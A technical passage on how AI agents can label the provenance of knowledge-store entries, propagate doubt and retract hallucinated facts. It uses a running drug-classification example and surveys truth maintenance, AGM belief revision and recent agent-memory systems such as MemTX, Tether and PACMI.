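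The software that calls the model should fill in these fields. It has a log of the call, whereas a model asked for its source can generate a plausible reference the same way it generated the drug class. When only the model can supply a field, such as the passage it relied on, the software should mark that field as the model's claim and check it separately. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works on recording what agents do, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat how a record was produced as a separate attribute. They found that earlier surveys of related topics had not done so.

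### Storing labels

Many knowledge graphs use RDF, a data model from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) that stores facts as triples. A triple has no room for a provenance label, so the label has to be stored outside the triple.

One option is a named graph, which is a set of triples with its own identifier. The software can put all the triples from one model call into one named graph and attach the label to that identifier. This works well when many entries share an origin. If every entry has its own history, the store needs a separate graph for each.

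The other option is to annotate single statements. W3C's *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026) adds a way for one triple to refer to another:

```
:amoxicillin :inClass :macrolides .

:r1 rdf:reifies <<( :amoxicillin :inClass :macrolides )>> ;
    prov:wasAttributedTo :drugModel ;
    prov:generatedAtTime "2026-12-01T09:14:00Z"^^xsd:dateTime .
```

The first line asserts the fact. The rest creates `:r1`, an identifier for this particular claim, and attaches a source and a time to it. A second source for the same fact would get its own identifier. Without the first line, the store would describe the claim but not assert it, which is convenient for entries that still need evidence.

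The terms that begin with `prov:` come from PROV, a W3C vocabulary from 2013. PROV describes entities such as documents and claims, activities that produce or use them, and agents that bear responsibility. An agent in this sense can be a person, an organization or a program.

RDF 1.2 is close to being a standard. On 7 April 2026, the document that defines its data model became a Candidate Recommendation, the stage at which W3C gathers experience from developers. Reaching that stage took the working group more than three years (Lassila, 2026). W3C's *rdf-concepts cover page* still listed the document at that stage in September, so RDF 1.1 remained the latest full Recommendation. Named graphs are already part of RDF 1.1, so they are the safer choice for a system that must work with existing software.

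### From premises to a conclusion

A derived conclusion also needs a label, which the reasoner can compute from the labels of the premises. Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007) introduced the standard method in *Provenance Semirings*. They wanted data-sharing databases to be able to set conditions on whom to trust and to pass on deletions.

The method covers rules without "not", so suppose the designer requires positive evidence that a patient tolerates a class of drugs:

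```
tolerates(P,C) :- took_safely(P,D), in_class(D,C).
may_give(P,D)  :- prescribed(P,D), in_class(D,C), tolerates(P,C).
```

Ana has safely taken erythromycin and azithromycin, which really are macrolides. The model has added the false entry that amoxicillin is one too. Each doubtful entry gets a letter:

- *p*: Ana has a prescription for amoxicillin.
- *m*: Amoxicillin is a macrolide.
- *e*: Ana took erythromycin safely.
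- *a*: Ana took azithromycin safely.

The reasoner can derive the permission in two ways, one through each drug that Ana took. Premises used together are multiplied, and alternative derivations are added:

*pme* + *pma*

This expression is the conclusion's label. "Times" and "plus" have no fixed meaning yet, so the agent can keep one expression and read it in several ways. A semiring is a set of values with two operations that follow the usual laws of addition and multiplication, but it need not allow subtraction or division. Green and colleagues proved that evaluating the stored expression in any commutative semiring (where the order of multiplication does not matter) gives the same result as running the query on those values from the start.

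Suppose trust level 3 means that a person checked the entry, level 2 that it came from a document, and level 1 that it came from a model's memory. The prescription has level 3, Ana's drug history has level 2, and the false class has level 1. Suppose also that *p* is certain and that *m*, *e* and *a* are independent, with probabilities 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8.

| Reading | "Times" | "Plus" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
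| Trust level | take the lowest | take the highest | 1 |
| Lower bound on probability | multiply | take the highest | 0.54 |
| List of sources | combine the lists | combine the lists | *p*, *m*, *e*, *a* |

The trust level is 1 because both derivations depend on the model's claim. The probability is that of the more probable derivation, which is a lower bound on the chance that at least one derivation has only true premises.

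The list of sources is the least informative label because it does not show that the permission survives the loss of *e* but not the loss of *m*. Green and colleagues give an example with two query answers that both list the sources *r* and *s*. Their full labels are 2*r*² + *rs* and 2*s*² + *rs*, so the first answer can be derived from *r* alone and the second from *s* alone. If *s* is unreliable, only the first answer is safe. An agent can use the same expressions to decide which conclusions to withdraw when it removes a false entry.

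The original rule for `may_give` had the condition `not allergic(P,C)`, so the permission depended partly on a missing entry, which has no letter to include in a label. A label that lists only the prescription and the drug class would leave out the assumption that Ana's allergy list is complete. The designer would have to record that assumption as a separate entry.

### Counting shared evidence once

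The probability that at least one derivation holds is harder to calculate than the lower bound. The two derivations of Ana's permission have probabilities of 0.54 and 0.48. Adding these gives 1.02, which is not a probability at all. The usual formula for independent events gives

1 − (1 − 0.54)(1 − 0.48) ≈ 0.76

This is also wrong. Both derivations need amoxicillin to be a macrolide, which has a probability of only 0.6, so the result cannot exceed 0.6. The formula counts the false class as evidence twice. The correct calculation takes the shared premise once and multiplies it by the chance that Ana took at least one of the two drugs safely:

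0.6 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.588

Tammet (2026), in *Structure-Preserving Uncertainty Propagation in First-Order Proof Search*, describes how the theorem prover GK avoids this error. GK searches for several proofs of a conclusion, then replays each one to find out exactly which uncertain entries and rules it used. If two proofs have probabilities *P*₁ and *P*₂, and the premises they share have a joint probability *h*, the chance that at least one proof holds is

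*P*₁ + *P*₂ − *P*₁*P*₂ / *h*

For Ana, this is 0.54 + 0.48 − 0.2592/0.6, which again gives 0.588. With three or more proofs, GK has to compare the full sets of premises, because repeating the two-proof formula doesn't correctly account for the premises the proofs share. In one of Tammet's examples, the correct value was 0.898, but repeating the formula gave 0.832 and ignoring some of the overlap gave 0.917.

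Tammet also simulated pairs of proofs with four premises each, up to four of them shared. GK's formula came within 0.0007 of the simulated result every time. An earlier version of GK, which used only the number of shared premises, was off by as much as 0.021. Its error was larger when the shared premises had unequal probabilities. In one such case, it gave 0.740 when the correct value was 0.664.

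Counting a premise twice can also make a result too low. If a premise with probability 0.7 leads to a conclusion through two rules with confidences 0.8 and 0.9, the conclusion's support is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.504. A program that multiplies by 0.7 at both steps gets 0.353.

GK also weighs the evidence against a premise before using it. If a pharmacist records with a confidence of 0.95 that amoxicillin is not a macrolide, this outweighs the model's 0.6 confidence that it is, and GK no longer uses the model's claim to support Ana's permission. GK does not make the closed-world assumption, so it never treats a missing allergy record as evidence that Ana has no allergy.

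GK calculates the overlap exactly for up to 20 proofs and approximates it for more. Its search may also miss some proofs. More importantly, GK takes the confidences it receives as given, so an overconfident model still leads to overconfident conclusions.

### PAGR: no promotion by score

An agent also needs a policy for what each label allows. PAGR sorts every statement into one of three classes. A base statement has direct support from evidence the system has accepted. A derived statement follows from base statements by approved rules and comes with a proof that a program can check. Everything else is a hypothesis, including whatever a language model proposes.

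Only new evidence or a valid proof can turn a hypothesis into a base or derived statement. A confidence score, similarity score or assertion by a model can't. The false class of amoxicillin therefore remains a hypothesis however often or confidently the model repeats it, and the reasoner can't use it to derive a permission.

Wang and Wu still allow a model to read documents, but they distinguish what a passage states from how the model interprets it. The model's output establishes only its interpretation, so an independent check has to establish that the passage states the fact. They suggest that designers measure how often this check is wrong.

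Wang and Wu's main theorem is that replacing the language model, or any other learned component, can change which accepted facts the system finds but not the standard for accepting them. They admit that this follows almost immediately from the design. It is still useful in practice, because a developer can switch models without re-examining the guarantee. The guarantee assumes that the base statements and rules are true.

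Much therefore depends on the independent check, and the kinds that Wang and Wu accept differ greatly in strength. They include human approval, a second extractor and a type check. If a model wrongly extracts from a guideline that amoxicillin is a macrolide, the error would pass a type check and become a base statement.

Like deferral, the policy suits permissions better than warnings, because a closed-world rule that excludes hypotheses treats a suspected allergy as absent. This problem doesn't affect PAGR's own rules, which contain no "not", but it does affect many agents' rules.

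### MemTX: from tentative to safe for action

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTX*, take a more gradual approach. Their system manages a memory that several agents share. Each record has a label with its source, the source's authority, the writer's confidence, the period for which it is valid, who may see it, and the records it came from. A new record starts as tentative and can advance to committed and then to safe for action. To be committed, it has to pass four checks:

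1. **Evidence.** The writer's confidence is at least 0.6, or the source's authority is at least 0.9, as it is for users and highly trusted tools.
2. **Validity.** The record applies at the current time.
3. **Conflict.** No better record gives a different value for the same thing. A source with more authority replaces one with less, and a tie between different sources goes to the user. A write based on an outdated view of the store fails whatever its authority.
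4. **Dependencies.** None of the records it came from is being withdrawn.

Before an action that cannot be undone, such as a refund, a gate checks for tentative records still awaiting a decision. If it finds any that were not in the agent's starting view of the store, it blocks the action. For the riskiest tasks, the store must also contain at least one record that is safe to act on.

MemTX would compare the sources' authority and replace the model's entry with the pharmacist's correction, whereas a simple consistency check would reject the correction because the false class arrived first. But until the correction arrives, MemTX offers less protection than PAGR. If the model gives the false class a confidence of 0.95, the entry passes the first check, and it will probably pass the others because no recorded entry conflicts with it.

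Li and colleagues tested MemTX against eight alternatives with five language models. The main set had 60 cases with a trap, such as a wrong tool result or an outdated record, and 30 ordinary cases to penalize excessive caution. A harder set of 56 cases combined several traps. The table shows the share of cases each system handled correctly.

| Model | Main set: MemTX | Main set: best alternative | Harder set: MemTX | Harder set: best alternative |
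|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 95.6% | 82.2% | 87.5% | 67.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 81.1% | 67.8% | 51.8% | 44.6% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 94.4% | 83.3% | 89.3% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 92.2% | 81.1% | 91.1% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.6% | 77.8% | 92.9% | 76.8% |

MemTX was clearly better in most comparisons and about equal to the best alternative with GPT-5.5 on the main set. In another test, with 24 refund decisions, MemTX never took an irreversible action based on a wrong value. With GPT-5.5 it completed all 24, while the alternative that had matched it on the main set completed half and did harm in a quarter.

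The researchers wrote the cases to exercise MemTX's features, so the results show that those features work, but not how often an ordinary agent would need them. The tests also show which parts of the label matter. Removing any one of the conflict check, the inherited permissions or the withdrawal of dependent records reduced success on the main set by about 11 percentage points. In runs with scripted actions instead of a language model, lowering the confidence threshold until every record passed changed none of the safety results.

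### How labels fail

The simplest failure is that the reasoner ignores the labels. The condition `in_class(D,C)` matches any drug class in the store, whoever supplied it. To make the label count, the designer has to include it in the rule:

```
may_give(P,D) :- prescribed(P,D), in_class(D,C),
                 status(D,C,base), not allergic(P,C).
```

A gate can also check the wrong label. The stricter form of MemTX's gate requires a record that is safe for action, but Li and colleagues confirmed that a record unrelated to the action can satisfy this requirement.

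A label can also cite a real source that does not support the entry. Wang, Zhang and colleagues distinguish what influenced an outcome from what supports it, since a false memory can cause an action without being evidence for anything. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, gives the example of a clinical tool stating that a patient's kidney function is within the safe range for a drug. The tool has retrieved the drug's official label, which contradicts this, but it reports 95 percent support for its recommendation because its score counts only evidence in favor.

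Koomullil's own check also counts evidence against each claim. On questions about Wikipedia passages, it caught every contradiction he inserted and wrongly blocked 6.4 percent of the other answers. A check based on text similarity had to wrongly block 26.6 percent of them to catch as many contradictions. The test used artificial contradictions, and its final version followed several revisions of the hypotheses, so performance on natural errors may be worse. The check cannot help when the retrieved documents contain the same error as the claim.

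Restatement is the hardest failure to prevent. When a model repeats a false entry from its prompt, the copy can return to the store with a better label than the original. Suppose the agent files the model's summary of Ana's treatment as a document and extracts amoxicillin's class from it. The new entry has a source text, a location and a valid hash, and the passage does state that amoxicillin is a macrolide. Under PAGR, the new entry could become a base statement if the admission policy accepts summaries as sources. In GK, a statement entered twice counts as two sources, so support for the class would rise from 0.6 to 0.84 with no new evidence.

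MemTX's tests included similar cases, in which an agent copied private information into a shared summary and then acted on it. All nine systems, including MemTX, failed every such case with every model. MemTX can block the copy if the agent declares which record it came from, but the agents did not. In another set of cases, MemTX rejected an outdated record, and the agent submitted it again. The second attempt started from a newer view of the store, so MemTX no longer treated the record as outdated. With three of the five models, none of the nine systems stopped the outdated record.

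The software could log every entry in the prompt and treat whatever the model writes as derived from all of them, rather than rely on the agent's declaration. The summary would then carry the label of the false class. But a prompt may contain hundreds of entries, and the model may have used only two, so after a few rounds nearly everything in the store would appear to depend on nearly everything else. Wang, Zhang and colleagues propose recording such connections only as possible contributions until something establishes actual support. A cautious agent could still refuse to count two entries linked this way as independent.

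## Withdrawing a false entry and everything that rests on it

Suppose the hospital formulary, the official list of drugs the hospital uses, lists amoxicillin as a penicillin, but the agent's store contains the model's false entry, `in_class(amoxicillin, macrolides)`. Even if the store also contains the true class, the rule for `may_give` can still use the false entry to permit the drug for Ana, so the agent has to remove that entry.

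If the agent derives permissions again for every query, deleting that entry is enough. The next search finds only penicillins as amoxicillin's class, reaches Ana's allergy and fails to derive permission. But many agents save their conclusions to avoid repeating work. This one may already have stored `may_give(ana, amoxicillin)`, put a dose in her treatment plan and ordered the drug from the pharmacy. Deleting the false entry leaves all of these in place, and a search for entries about macrolides would miss them because none of them mentions macrolides.

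Retraction removes an entry from the agent's current beliefs, along with every conclusion that has no other support. The agent can do this only if it has recorded which conclusions came from which entries.

### Doyle's truth maintenance system

In 1979 Jon Doyle described a program that keeps such a record, which he called a truth maintenance system. It runs alongside the reasoner, storing the inferences the reasoner draws and working out what the agent should currently believe. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) gives a short account of how such a system works.

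Every statement has a node, which is either "in" (believed) or "out" (not believed). A node is out when the agent has no valid reason to believe its statement, which may still be true. Each inference adds a justification to the node of its conclusion. The justification lists the nodes that must be in and the nodes that must be out for the inference to hold. The second list is for conclusions that depend on the absence of an entry, such as one recording a macrolide allergy. A node is in if at least one of its justifications holds.

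In Ana's case, the justifications might look like this:

| Statement | Must be in | Must be out |
|---|---|---|
| Amoxicillin is a macrolide | nothing | a better source gives another class |
| Ana may have amoxicillin | her prescription; amoxicillin is a macrolide | Ana is allergic to macrolides |
| Ana's plan includes amoxicillin | Ana may have amoxicillin | nothing |

The first row treats the model's claim as a default, which the agent believes until a better source disagrees. Before the formulary's report, every node in the last column is out, so all three statements are in. When the report arrives, the system relabels the nodes:

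1. "A better source gives another class" comes in.
2. The model's claim needed that node to be out and has no other justification, so it goes out.
3. Ana's permission needed the model's claim. The reasoner can try the rule again with penicillins, but that inference needs Ana's penicillin allergy to be out, and it is in. The permission goes out.
4. The dose in her plan needed the permission, so it goes out too.

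Carl, another patient with a prescription for amoxicillin, has no allergies on record. His permission also came from the false class. After the formulary's report, the reasoner can derive the same permission from the true class. This second justification holds because Carl has no penicillin allergy, so his permission is still in when the relabelling ends. A cruder program that deleted everything ever derived from the false class would have deleted his permission for a safe drug.

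Nodes that go out stay in the system with their justifications. If the formulary's report proves to be a misreading, the node in step 1 goes out again and the earlier beliefs come back without the reasoner repeating its inferences.

The system also forbids circular support. In the earlier example, the agent extracted the false class from a summary of Ana's treatment that relied on that class, so the class and the summary each have a justification that depends on the other. Both justifications would hold if both were in, but the system requires every chain of support to start outside the loop, so both go out. This would prevent repetitions of a false entry from counting as support for it, provided that the software recorded where the summary came from.

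A contradiction can also start the relabelling. If both classes of amoxicillin are labelled in, they violate the constraint that no drug has two classes. The system traces the violation back to the defaults that led to it, picks one, and withdraws it by labelling in a node that the default requires to be out. If the designer enters model claims as defaults and formulary entries as plain facts, the system therefore withdraws the model's claim when the two conflict. If two model claims conflict, both are defaults, and the system may well withdraw the true one.

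### Switching off a whole source

Doyle's system maintains one consistent set of beliefs at a time. De Kleer found this too restrictive for his work on electronic circuits, where he needed to compare several incompatible explanations. The restriction would also be awkward for a developer who wants to know which permissions would remain without any of the model's claims, because the system would have to relabel the store, report the result and then undo the changes.

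De Kleer's assumption-based version does most of this work in advance. Anything that the agent might have to give up becomes an assumption. Each conclusion then has a label, which lists the smallest sets of assumptions from which it follows. For Ana and Carl, four assumptions matter:

- *M*: the model is right that amoxicillin is a macrolide.
- *F*: the formulary is right that it is a penicillin.
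- *A*: Ana's allergy list is complete.
- *C*: Carl's allergy list is complete.

If the prescriptions and rules are certain, Ana's permission has the label {*A*, *M*}. Carl's has two sets, {*C*, *M*} and {*C*, *F*}, because either class is enough. These labels resemble the expressions in *Provenance Semirings*, where each set would be written as a product. *A* and *C* appear as explicit assumptions because justifications in the basic version of the system can't include "not".

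A conclusion's correct label has four properties. The conclusion follows from every set of assumptions in the label, and none of these sets leads to a contradiction. Every consistent set of assumptions that yields the conclusion contains one of the listed sets, and no listed set contains another. To check whether the conclusion holds under certain assumptions, the system only has to test whether they include every assumption in one of the listed sets.

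The system builds a conclusion's label from the labels of its premises. Suppose an order to the pharmacy needs both permissions. The system merges each set in one permission's label with each set in the other's, which gives {*A*, *C*, *M*} and {*A*, *C*, *M*, *F*}. Since a drug has only one class, *M* and *F* cannot both be true, and de Kleer calls such a combination a nogood. The system discards any set that contains a nogood, so the order's label is {*A*, *C*, *M*}. The order therefore depends on the model's claim, even though Carl's permission does not.

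To make an inference retractable, de Kleer adds one more assumption to its justification. Retracting the inference then means declaring that assumption contradictory. Several justifications can share an assumption, so a designer can attach the same one, *X*, to every entry from a particular model. The labels become:

| Conclusion | Label with *X* | Label after contradicting *X* |
|---|---|---|
| Ana may have amoxicillin | {*A*, *M*, *X*} | empty |
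| Carl may have amoxicillin | {*C*, *M*, *X*}, {*C*, *F*} | {*C*, *F*} |
| Order for both patients | {*A*, *C*, *M*, *X*} | empty |

One change withdraws every claim by that model and everything that depends on those claims. A developer who only wants to see the effect can leave *X* in place and search for conclusions where every set in the label contains *X*. De Kleer advises against deleting justifications directly. If a deleted justification had helped prove a contradiction, the system would have to restore sets it had ruled out, which could change any label in the store.

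Friedman, Rye and colleagues (2020), in *Provenance-Based Interpretation of Multi-Agent Information Analysis*, applied the idea to a fictional intelligence exercise. Their software had derived the location of a cargo ship, the *Lady Ada*, separately from the ship's own position signals, a shipping news site and a Twitter post. When they disabled all data that ships report about themselves, the two texts still supported the conclusion. When they also disabled the program that recognizes names in text, the conclusion had no support left. The example shows why an analyst should group entries by method as well as by source, since the news site and the post looked independent but both depended on that program. Friedman and colleagues warn that if an agent logs its provenance incompletely, the results become unusable or misleading.

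Labels can also become very large. Provan (1988) showed that the work of computing them grows exponentially with the number of assumptions for almost all logical expressions. De Kleer considered a thousand assumptions practical, because in real problems contradictions among a few assumptions rule out most combinations early. A store with millions of model-written entries could hardly keep a separate assumption for each, but it could keep one for each model version or document.

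### The AGM theory of belief revision

Once an agent has given up an entry, a truth maintenance system calculates what else must be removed, but it has no general theory of which entry to give up. The best-known theory of rational belief change is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) surveys the theory and its relation to the earlier truth maintenance systems.

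AGM describes an agent's beliefs as a belief set *K*, which contains every logical consequence of its members. There are three ways to change it. Expansion, *K* + α, adds a statement α and whatever follows. Contraction, *K* − α, removes beliefs until α no longer follows. Revision, *K* * α, adds α and keeps the result consistent. Revision combines the other two:

*K* * α = (*K* − ¬α) + α

To correct its entry on amoxicillin, the agent first gives up the false belief that amoxicillin is not a penicillin, then adds the true belief that it is.

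The theory lists conditions, called postulates, that revision should satisfy. The success postulate requires the resulting beliefs to include the new statement, α. Inclusion limits the result to what follows from the old beliefs and α together. Vacuity requires the agent to give up nothing if α is compatible with what it already believes. Consistency rules out a contradictory result unless α is contradictory. The two remaining basic postulates require the result to include its own consequences and to be the same for logically equivalent inputs.

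The postulates still leave a choice about which belief to give up. In this example, the agent believes that amoxicillin is not a penicillin because it also believes that amoxicillin is a macrolide and that no drug has two classes. Giving up either of these beliefs is enough to remove the conclusion, but logic alone cannot determine which. The postulates permit the agent to drop the constraint and keep the false belief that amoxicillin is a macrolide. AGM therefore needs a selection function, or a ranking of beliefs by how reluctant the agent is to give them up, which the theory calls epistemic entrenchment. AGM offers little guidance on where this ranking should come from.

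The success postulate does more harm in an agent that takes input from a language model, because the agent's beliefs would depend on which source supplied the latest statement. When the formulary corrects the model, the agent is right to accept the new statement. But if the correct class is already in the store and the model then outputs "amoxicillin is a macrolide", success requires the agent to accept that too and give up either the formulary's entry or the constraint. As Almeida and Casals point out, a new statement overrides even well-entrenched beliefs when it arrives, then loses its special status once the agent has accepted it.

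Belief sets also treat derived and basic beliefs alike. Ana's permission belongs to *K* in its own right, just as amoxicillin's class does. When the agent contracts *K* by the false claim that amoxicillin is a macrolide, the permission can stay, because it doesn't imply that claim on its own and contraction is meant to keep as much as possible. A selection function could remove the permission, but the postulates don't require it to. Doyle's system would have withdrawn the permission automatically.

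Recovery, another postulate for contraction, can bring a hallucination back. It requires that removing a belief and then adding it again restores everything the agent believed before. Suppose a model invents a note that Ana once had a life-threatening reaction to penicillin, so the agent also believes that she has had *some* reaction. The agent learns that there is no evidence of any reaction and gives up both beliefs. Later a nurse reports that Ana did have a reaction, without giving details. Under recovery, adding this true statement also restores the false belief that the reaction was life-threatening. Researchers have found many counterexamples like this, and some theories of contraction leave recovery out.

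### Belief bases, credibility and source ranking

A belief base avoids confusing basic beliefs with derived ones. It is a finite list of the statements the agent holds directly. The agent recomputes their consequences after each change, so every belief follows from what is still in the base. If the base contains the drug's class but not the permission, removing the class also removes the permission, unless the remaining entries support it. In the example of the invented reaction, the base contains only the life-threatening reaction. Once the agent deletes that entry, the nurse's report adds only that a reaction occurred.

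The guarantee fails if the agent stores its conclusions in the base. An entry such as `may_give(ana, amoxicillin)` then counts as basic, and deleting the entry for the drug's class does not remove it. Designers who want to save conclusions for speed should keep them outside the base, with their justifications.

The other option is to change the postulates. In credibility-limited revision, which Sven Ove Hansson and colleagues introduced in 2001, the agent first tests whether the input is credible. This replaces the success postulate with a weaker guarantee that the agent will either revise its beliefs in the usual way to include the input or leave them unchanged. Selective revision, a related method, accepts only part of an input, so an agent could accept that Ana had a rash and leave out the diagnosis of an allergy.

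The outcome then depends on what counts as credible. An operator that keeps the vacuity postulate must accept any input compatible with current beliefs. The false class of amoxicillin would have entered the store under this rule, just as it passed the consistency check. Credibility limits therefore work best for protecting good entries against later hallucinations. Catching a hallucination that enters before any conflicting entry requires a different test, such as checking for support in a source text.

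The provenance label can supply the ranking that AGM leaves open. A designer might rank human-written rules and constraints first, then the formulary, then entries extracted from documents, then entries from a model's memory. To resolve a conflict, the agent starts with an empty list and goes through its entries from highest rank to lowest, adding each one that is consistent with those already on the list. For amoxicillin, it adds the one-class constraint, then the formulary's class, and leaves out the model's conflicting class.

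This procedure guarantees a consistent result, and an entry is dropped only if it conflicts with entries of equal or higher rank. When entries differ in rank, their order of arrival doesn't matter, so a hallucination from a model's memory can't displace the formulary's entry even if it arrives first. MemTX's conflict check applies the same principle to pairs of records, letting a record from a source with more authority replace one from a source with less.

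If entries are ranked by source, an error in a high-ranking source will displace a model's correct claim. A hallucination that the model extracted from a real document gets the document's rank unless the label also records what extracted it. Between entries of equal rank, the outcome still depends on order. Exact belief revision also takes a lot of computation. Almeida and Casals describe the AGM operations as co-NP-complete in general, which makes them impractical for large stores unless the designer restricts the logic or accepts approximations.

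### Tether and the revoked key

Most current agent memories record no justifications. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the consequences in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, using simulated assistants that publish software, research datasets and manufactured parts. The assistants may publish an object only if it passes verification, which requires everything it depends on to pass too. Each check uses resources, so it helps to remember earlier verdicts.

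In one simulated history, a software library uses a machine-learning model signed with a cryptographic key. The agent checks all three in the first session, and they pass. In session 23, the user mentions that the key has been revoked. In session 29, the user asks to publish the library. The agent's memory contains a record that the library passed, which was true at the time, and the agent publishes the library. Neither of the user's messages connected the library to the key.

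Tether, the researchers' own system, adds one field to each verdict, listing the exact versions of the other objects it depends on. A language model fills in this field when it records the verdict, while it can still read the build log or other document that lists the dependencies. Whenever the agent consults its memory, a program follows these links through the whole store. If a verdict depends, directly or indirectly, on something that has failed or has a newer version on record, the agent sees the verdict as unsettled and can check it again. Each verdict has only one justification in Doyle's sense, so the agent relies on a new check instead of an alternative justification.

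The main test had 2,903 decisions, of which 1,364 concerned objects with an upstream failure. The agent and the memory both ran on OpenAI's gpt-6-luna.

| Memory | Upstream-failing objects published | Checks per request |
|---|---|---|
| Separate facts, no links | 62% (844) | 1.08 |
| Tether | 0.3% (4) | 2.54 |
| No memory, check everything | 0% | 4.05 |

When facts were stored separately, the agent published 55 percent of failing objects one step from the failure and 71 percent of those three or more steps away. Letting both the agent and the model that wrote its memory see the entire store helped only partly. The agent still published 25 percent of failing objects, so seeing all the facts did not replace following the links.

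A simpler safeguard, distrusting every earlier verdict as soon as anything failed, was as safe as Tether for upstream failures but needed about a third more checks. Tether also withdrew some verdicts unnecessarily, because any newer version of a dependency triggers a new check. This affected 9.6 percent of the records about versions that still passed.

The researchers also tried saving each withdrawal in the store instead of recalculating it at every reading. The share of failing objects published rose to 2.0 percent, because the language model that updated the memory later read values that nobody had stated and left more failed objects marked as passing. A designer who uses a language model to maintain a store should probably not show it calculated beliefs.

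These results depend on recording the links. In a separate set of histories, Wang and colleagues sometimes had the user state the dependencies in a different session from the verdict:

| When the user stated the dependencies | Links recorded | Failing objects published: Tether | Failing objects published: separate facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the verdict | 100% | 0.6% | 57.5% |
| In an earlier session | 84% | 9.4% | 58.9% |
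| In a later session | 66% | 22.1% | 62.5% |

Nearly all the failures came from missing links. The agent published 40 of the 81 failing objects that had a missing link in the chain behind them, but only 1 of the 370 whose chain was complete. A weaker model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, had the same difficulty even with everything in one session. When it was both writer and agent, Tether published 30 percent of the upstream-failing objects. About half of these had a missing link, and in the rest the model had never recorded the failure.

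When a logic engine derives `may_give(ana, amoxicillin)`, it can record the exact premises without help from a language model. Links to premises are more likely to be missing when a language model writes a summary or draws a conclusion in prose and the agent commits the result to the store.

### PACMI's test of propagation

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, describe a system that similarly passes doubt along links but distinguishes several degrees of it. In their running example, a memory that a hotel has rooms on 10 January supports a claim that the user can stay there, and a decision relies on that claim. When the agent learns that the hotel is sold out, PACMI marks the memory as superseded, the claim as needing verification, and the decision as historical. Anything without a link to the memory stays active, even if it concerns hotels.

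PACMI keeps the old records because a user may ask about the past. It answered all historical questions correctly, while a method that had a language model rewrite outdated memories answered 42 percent correctly.

The researchers tested PACMI on 100 cases with three questions each. The full system made 3 errors in the 300 answers, and a version without propagation made 11. If propagation had no effect, a gap at least this large would still appear in nearly 6 percent of such experiments (p = 0.057), so the difference is not statistically significant. The result doesn't show that propagation is useless either, because each case had only six old memories and the answering model received up to five records at a time, nearly always including the new evidence. The model could often infer from these records that an old claim no longer held. In a large store, the records it received would more often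 lack the relevant evidence, which is the situation where Tether's advantage appeared.

The comparison also did not test the hardest part of the job, finding the dependency links, because the benchmark's annotations supplied them. Every case also had the same chain of two links. Tether's results with incomplete links suggest that PACMI would perform worse if it had to extract its own. Two other components of PACMI affected its answers more than propagation did. Removing the preserved history lowered overall accuracy from 99 to 77 percent. Removing the check for questions that assume an outdated fact lowered it to 83 percent and raised the number of errors on 100 such questions from 3 to 50.

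### Outdated premises and hallucinated ones

Tether and PACMI were both tested on premises that had once been true. The key was valid until someone revoked it, and the hotel had rooms until it sold out. Neither experiment included a premise that a model had made up. Propagation should work the same way for hallucinated entries, though, because it uses only the links and the fact that a premise has been withdrawn. Doyle's relabelling of Ana's permission would be the same if the entry calling amoxicillin a macrolide had once been true.

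How far back the agent has to look depends on when the entry became false. If a key was valid until Tuesday, anything the agent published on Monday was properly verified, so only later actions need review. A hallucinated class was wrong from the moment the agent committed it, so the agent has to review every action that relied on it.

Hallucinated entries also need a different status from outdated ones. If the agent marks amoxicillin's false drug class as historical, it could later tell a user that amoxicillin was once a macrolide. The store should record when the agent accepted the entry, when it withdrew it, and that the entry was never true. PACMI's software can mark records as invalid so that they are never retrieved, but the benchmark did not use this feature.

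### Finding the entry and undoing its effects

A false entry must be identified before it can be retracted. The amoxicillin error was identified through the formulary, and the SAMI error through a student's complaint. There is often a notice when a premise becomes outdated, such as when a key is revoked, but there is none when a language model makes something up.

Even an announcement may not be enough. Wang and colleagues also used 24 real security advisories about software written in the programming language Go. When the user forwarded an advisory and asked for a new check, the agent with Tether published none of the software that depended on the affected versions, while the agent with a memory of separate facts published 62 percent. When the user mentioned the advisory only in passing, giving just a range of version numbers, the models that maintained the two memories failed to mark most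 of the affected versions. With either memory, the agent then published about two thirds of the affected versions. The agent with Tether still held back the software that depended on them, but only because the store listed newer versions. Without that trigger, it would have published 54 percent of the dependent software.

Justifications can narrow the search for a false entry once a conclusion is visibly wrong. If a pharmacist rejects the order for Ana's amoxicillin, her label {*A*, *M*, *X*} lists the entries that could be false. De Kleer had used this approach earlier to diagnose faulty circuits. Each assumption was that one component worked, so a measurement that contradicted the predictions narrowed the fault to a few components. The best next measurement was the one that would reveal the most about the assumptions not yet verified. For Ana, that would be looking up the drug's class.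 But if nobody questions the order, there is no contradiction to trace, and the false entry stays in the knowledge base.

Retraction also cannot reverse what the agent has already done. Withdrawing the permission removes the next dose from Ana's plan, but it does not undo the dose she has already taken. It also cannot restore a deleted file or unsend a message. The agent can, however, follow the justifications forward from the false class to every patient who received amoxicillin because of it, and alert their doctors.

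Withdrawal works only if the record of an action does not depend on the permission for it. If the designer derives `given(ana, amoxicillin)` from `may_give(ana, amoxicillin)`, retracting the permission also withdraws the record of the dose when a doctor treating Ana's reaction to the drug needs it. The record should rest on the nurse's entry or the infusion pump's log, which remains true even if the reason for giving the drug was bad.

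## Reasoning with a store that contains contradictions

An agent sometimes has two conflicting entries and no good reason to retract either. Suppose the store lists amoxicillin under both `macrolides` and `penicillins`, and the provenance labels do not favor one over the other. A pharmacist could quickly settle the question, but none is available overnight, and other patients need decisions about other drugs. The one-class constraint makes this store contradictory, so a classical reasoner can prove anything from it, and an answer-set solver returns no answers.

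The agent can keep working in several ways until someone resolves the conflict. A paraconsistent logic keeps both entries but prevents the contradiction from implying every other statement. A weighted constraint solver restores consistency by dropping the set of entries with the lowest total weight. Consistent query answering accepts only the answers that hold under every minimal repair of the store.

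### Statements with both support and refutation

*How a computer might think* (2026) defines a paraconsistent logic as one in which a contradiction does not imply every statement. Nuel Belnap proposed the best-known version for computers in 1977. It has four truth values instead of two, because a computer's sources may have told it that a statement is true, that it is false, both, or neither.

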